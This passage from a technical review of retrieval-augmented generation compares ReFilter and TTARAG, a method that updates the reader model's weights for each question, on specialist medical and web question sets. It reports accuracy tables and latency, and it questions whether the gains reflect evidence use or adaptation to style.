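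Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia as the collection even for the medical questions, so ReFilter was never tested on research abstracts. Its success therefore does not refute the narrower claim about specialist passages. Wikipedia would rarely contain the particular papers behind PubMedQA, and the two larger readers reached only 56.0% and 56.8% on that set, barely above the score for always answering "yes". Some of the gain on the other sets could come from learning answer formats, since the general examples include multiple-choice questions from OpenbookQA.

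ReFilter needs labelled general examples and access to the reader's internal states, but no labels or text from the new field. It takes 280 milliseconds per question, compared with 212 for ordinary retrieval, but is the faster of the two when the system handles 64 questions at once. It cannot supply evidence that the retriever missed. It also compresses up to 768 tokens into one vector, which could easily lose an exact dose or percentage.

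### Updating the reader for each question

TTARAG, from January 2026, adapts the reader while it is in use. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed it as a remedy for shifts in specialist fields. For each question q, the system retrieves passages and splits each one at its first punctuation mark. It then trains the reader to predict the rest of the passage from the beginning:

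loss = − Σ log P(rest of passage | beginning of passage, q)

The main tests use three passages for this training, so the weights change only slightly. The updated reader then answers the question with the retrieved passages in its prompt. The system restores the original weights before the next question.

Sun and colleagues count six specialist domains, although one is an "open" category of general questions. The first five rows come from CRAG, a set of questions with web pages as sources. Each cell shows accuracy with ordinary retrieval, then with TTARAG.

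| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | ChatGLM3-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.4 → 20.1 | 14.7 → 16.4 | 9.8 → 14.0 |
| Sports | 27.6 → 29.5 | 23.2 → 25.8 | 18.7 → 22.1 |
| Music | 34.9 → 37.7 | 36.5 → 40.7 | 31.4 → 33.5 |
| Films | 31.3 → 34.6 | 30.4 → 33.8 | 22.4 → 25.5 |
| Open | 42.4 → 41.5 | 39.2 → 41.1 | 33.4 → 38.1 |
| BioASQ | 55.6 → 75.0 | 54.1 → 71.8 | 51.4 → 58.4 |
| PubMedQA | 46.6 → 57.4 | 47.6 → 54.0 | 19.8 → 44.8 |

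TTARAG's medical gains are far larger than its others, but it seems mostly to have brought the reader back to a normal score. Larger medical gains are what we would expect if the update helped the reader with unfamiliar text, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. ChatGLM's 19.8% on PubMedQA is well below random guessing. Llama-3.1-8B's 55.6% on BioASQ is about 21 points below the 76.5% that Chen and colleagues report for the older Llama-3-8B without passages, though the two studies may have used different questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, raised Llama-3.1-8B's PubMedQA score by 7.0 points, about two-thirds of TTARAG's gain.

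Sun and colleagues also tested three general retrieval-tuned readers, including Self-RAG. All three did worse overall on CRAG than the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model, and they conclude that such training generalises poorly. However, the three models trailed by 5.7 to 12.5 points on the open questions but by only 0.1 to 3.3 on finance, and two of them beat the chat model on BioASQ. Domain shift would predict larger deficits on the specialist questions. Self-RAG's PubMedQA score was 43.4% in this study but 71.2% in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so it also depends heavily on the test set-up or model version.

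### Evidence or style

TTARAG trains the reader to continue a passage, which is mostly practice with vocabulary and style. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) used the same idea, updating a model on similar texts before it predicted a new one. A replication, *Reproducibility Report* (2025), found that predictions tended to improve most on specialised and structured text, such as parliamentary records and computer code. But both studies measured how well the model predicted text, and a model can get better at predicting the wording of abstracts without getting better at drawing conclusions from them.

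Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested more directly what a weight update contributes. They trained a small set of added weights on each passage, using a rewritten version and three generated questions, then asked about 2025 news stories that the models could not have known. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% of the questions with no help, 20.3% with the updated weights, 69.8% with the passages in the prompt and 77.2% with both. The update by itself stored few facts, but it made the model better at using the text.

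Some of that improvement may come from general practice at the task. As a control, Tang and colleagues trained one set of weights on 400 mixed examples and used it for every question. With the right passages in the prompt, these shared weights raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a multi-step test from 28.3% to 47.3%, compared with 40.0% for the passage-specific weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the passage-specific weights were clearly better. The combined method also beat ordinary retrieval when every passage was irrelevant, which knowledge from the passages can't explain.

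TTARAG's update is lighter and uses no questions, so it probably stores even fewer facts. Sun and colleagues did not run the most useful control, which would update the reader on unrelated biomedical passages and then give it the usual ones. If accuracy rose as much, the reader would be adjusting to style or format. A second control could update the reader on ordinary web text. A similar gain there would mean that even biomedical style was unnecessary.

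TTARAG needs no labels and no separate training corpus, but it needs access to the reader's weights for every question. It took 2.45 seconds per question on one A100 processor, compared with 0.36 for ordinary retrieval. The update cannot check whether a passage is relevant or true, so when retrieval returns a bad one, TTARAG trains the reader on it just before the reader answers.
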